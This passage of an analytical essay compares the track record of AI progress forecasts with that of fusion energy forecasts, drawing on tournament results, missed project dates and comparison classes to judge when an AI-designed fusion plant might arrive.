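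AI already seems close to completing one of the tasks, turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, though the suggested test requires success on all 20 papers. The discoveries have to happen "with little or no human involvement", which might exclude the Riemann proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses how much Alpöge guided the work. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that involve physical action, so even a clear win for Brundage would be little evidence that AI could build a power plant.

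### Fusion's missed dates

Some fusion forecasts gave fixed dates that can be checked, unlike the old joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. In 1976 a US government plan gave several dates for a demonstration plant, depending on the budget. The plant would run by 1990 with the most funding and never with the least. Actual spending was near or below the bottom of that range, so the plan was arguably right about the effect of low funding.

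The National Ignition Facility aimed to achieve ignition by autumn 2012 but did not do so until December 2022. ITER missed its 2018 date for first plasma. SPARC's two-year delay is short by comparison.

Altman has made forecasts about fusion as well as AI. In a July 2022 blog post, he wrote that Helion, a fusion company he has invested in, was on pace in 2024 to get more energy out of fusion than it put in and to resolve all the questions it needed to answer to design a mass-producible generator. The first prediction failed, because Polaris, the machine Helion built for that goal, only began running in December 2024. The second is vaguer, but if Helion had settled every design question by 2024, it should be fairly sure of its dates by now. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant that would start up in 2028, but in 2026 it began to hedge about when it will sell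 power. It could still meet the 2028 date, but that looks doubtful.

In 2022, Altman predicted an achievement similar to the milestone of a validated design. He expected it in about two years, but more than four have passed and it has not happened. His forecasts about AI have missed by less.

### Why do the records differ?

The best evidence comes from a tournament in which the same people forecast both AI and energy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the first 38 questions.

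| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

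Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in energy. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about the Olympiad and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. A general bias towards optimism or pessimism can't explain errors in opposite directions, so the cause must lie in the fields.

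The biggest reason for the difference between AI and fusion is probably how quickly each field gets feedback. An AI company can train and test several models in a year and learn from each one. Fusion engineers may get one new machine in a decade, and a cracked weld or a late magnet delays all the work that depends on it. Investors also gave AI companies more money than almost anyone expected, while governments gave fusion much less than its planners had asked for.

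The comparison is also slightly unfair to fusion, because different kinds of people made the forecasts. Most of the AI forecasts that underestimated progress came from outsiders, while most fusion dates come from the people building the machines, who need to attract money and assume that little will go wrong. AI companies have also been too optimistic, taking up to three times as long as they predicted, on Todd's figures. That is proportionally about as bad as ITER, which was planned to take eight years from the start of construction to first plasma and is now expected to take 25 years to reach its first fusion experiments. The AI companies' delays look small because most of their scored forecasts covered only months.

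This makes it hard to apply their record to longer forecasts. If company leaders tend to be about a year late however long the forecast, something they promise in ten years would take about 11 years. If they take up to three times as long as they say, it could take 30. Both patterns fit forecasts of six months, so the scores so far don't show which is right.

Not all progress in physical technology is slower than forecast. Brooks admits that he did not foresee how much more SpaceX would use its Falcon 9 rocket, which already worked. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of 38% a year. Getting a new rocket to work took longer than he expected, and SpaceX's Starship never reached orbit in those eight years.

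### Which record applies to an AI-designed plant?

Forecasters often start from how similar past cases, called a comparison class, turned out. Suppose someone guesses in 2026 that an AI-designed plant is ten years away. They might halve that and say 2031 if they think of AI benchmarks, where progress has often taken half as long as expected or less, or double it and say 2046 if they think of fusion projects. The dates differ by 15 years only because of the comparison class, not because the forecaster has learned anything new about AI or fusion. Halving and doubling are round numbers, and the records would support larger corrections in both directions.

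The right class depends on the milestone.

| Milestone | Closest earlier forecasts | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Design on paper | AI tests, and AI agents taking over whole jobs | Too slow for tests, too fast for jobs |
| Validated design | Ignition, SPARC, ITER, Helion | Too fast |
| Working plant | First machines of a new type, such as Starship | Too fast |
| Commercial power | Cheap hydrogen, electric cars, Falcon 9 launches | Usually too fast, with large exceptions |

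For a design on paper, the record of AI forecasts is mostly more relevant than that of fusion forecasts, because a design requires no construction and its calculations resemble the tests that models have mastered earlier than predicted. But a full engineering design is also a long, messy job that has to meet many people's requirements, and forecasts of when agents would take over such jobs have been too early. A forecaster could reasonably move the date for the calculations much earlier and leave the date for the finished drawings roughly where it was.

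The record of fusion forecasts is a much closer comparison than the record of AI forecasts for predicting when AI could produce a validated design. Running experiments is the slow part, and no past case shows AI reducing how many are needed. A forecaster who relies on the AI record is assuming that AI will reduce that number, which skeptics dispute.

There is no track record for building a working fusion plant. The nearest substitute is the record of other first-of-a-kind machines, which tend to be late even when their designers are excellent. Delays in validation, the milestone before this one, also carry over. If validation takes five years longer than planned, the plant will usually be about five years late too, unless its builders start before the results are in.

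Comparisons for commercial fusion power vary the most. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. The prediction annoyed some people, who thought it too gloomy, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Falcon 9 shows that use of a good machine can grow much faster than a careful observer expects, once it works and its owner wants many more launches. Whether fusion plants would spread as quickly as Falcon 9 launches or as slowly as electric cars depends mostly on their cost, which no one can know until the first few have run.

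AI's record therefore matters most for the first milestone and progressively less for the second and third. It could matter somewhat more again for the fourth if AI found a plant design that was cheap to copy. Headlines that AI will "solve fusion" by some year usually assume that all four milestones will come as quickly as the first. The reply that fusion is always 30 years away makes the opposite mistake by assuming that calculation will be as slow as construction.

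### How much should a short record count?

Eighteen months of surprises are evidence that AI will keep beating forecasts, but most of the missed forecasts in the tables share one cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will keep beating forecasts for the next ten years. If the recent record as a whole is twice as likely in that case as in the alternative, they should raise their estimate to 67%. If they treated ten missed forecasts as independent, each twice as likely in that case, they would wrongly raise it to 99.9%.

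Forecasters' short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-term views are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no link between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. The accurate forecasters held views across the whole range.

The surprises should still change some minds. People who doubted that AI could design a fusion plant because they thought it could not do original mathematics this century, or a day's technical work alone, no longer have that reason. The scores provide almost no evidence about neutron damage or construction, which are other reasons for doubt.

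Fusion's record is longer, but it also contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. ITER alone accounts for several of the famous missed dates, and low public funding delayed many projects at once. Companies with private money and stronger magnets might do better. When Commonwealth Fusion Systems started in 2018, it and its partners at MIT aimed to have a plant running within 15 years. Its current date for its ARC plant, the early 2030s, still fits that goal. SPARC, the company's demonstration machine, is already two years late. It will be the first real test of whether the newer companies should be judged separately from earlier fusion projects.
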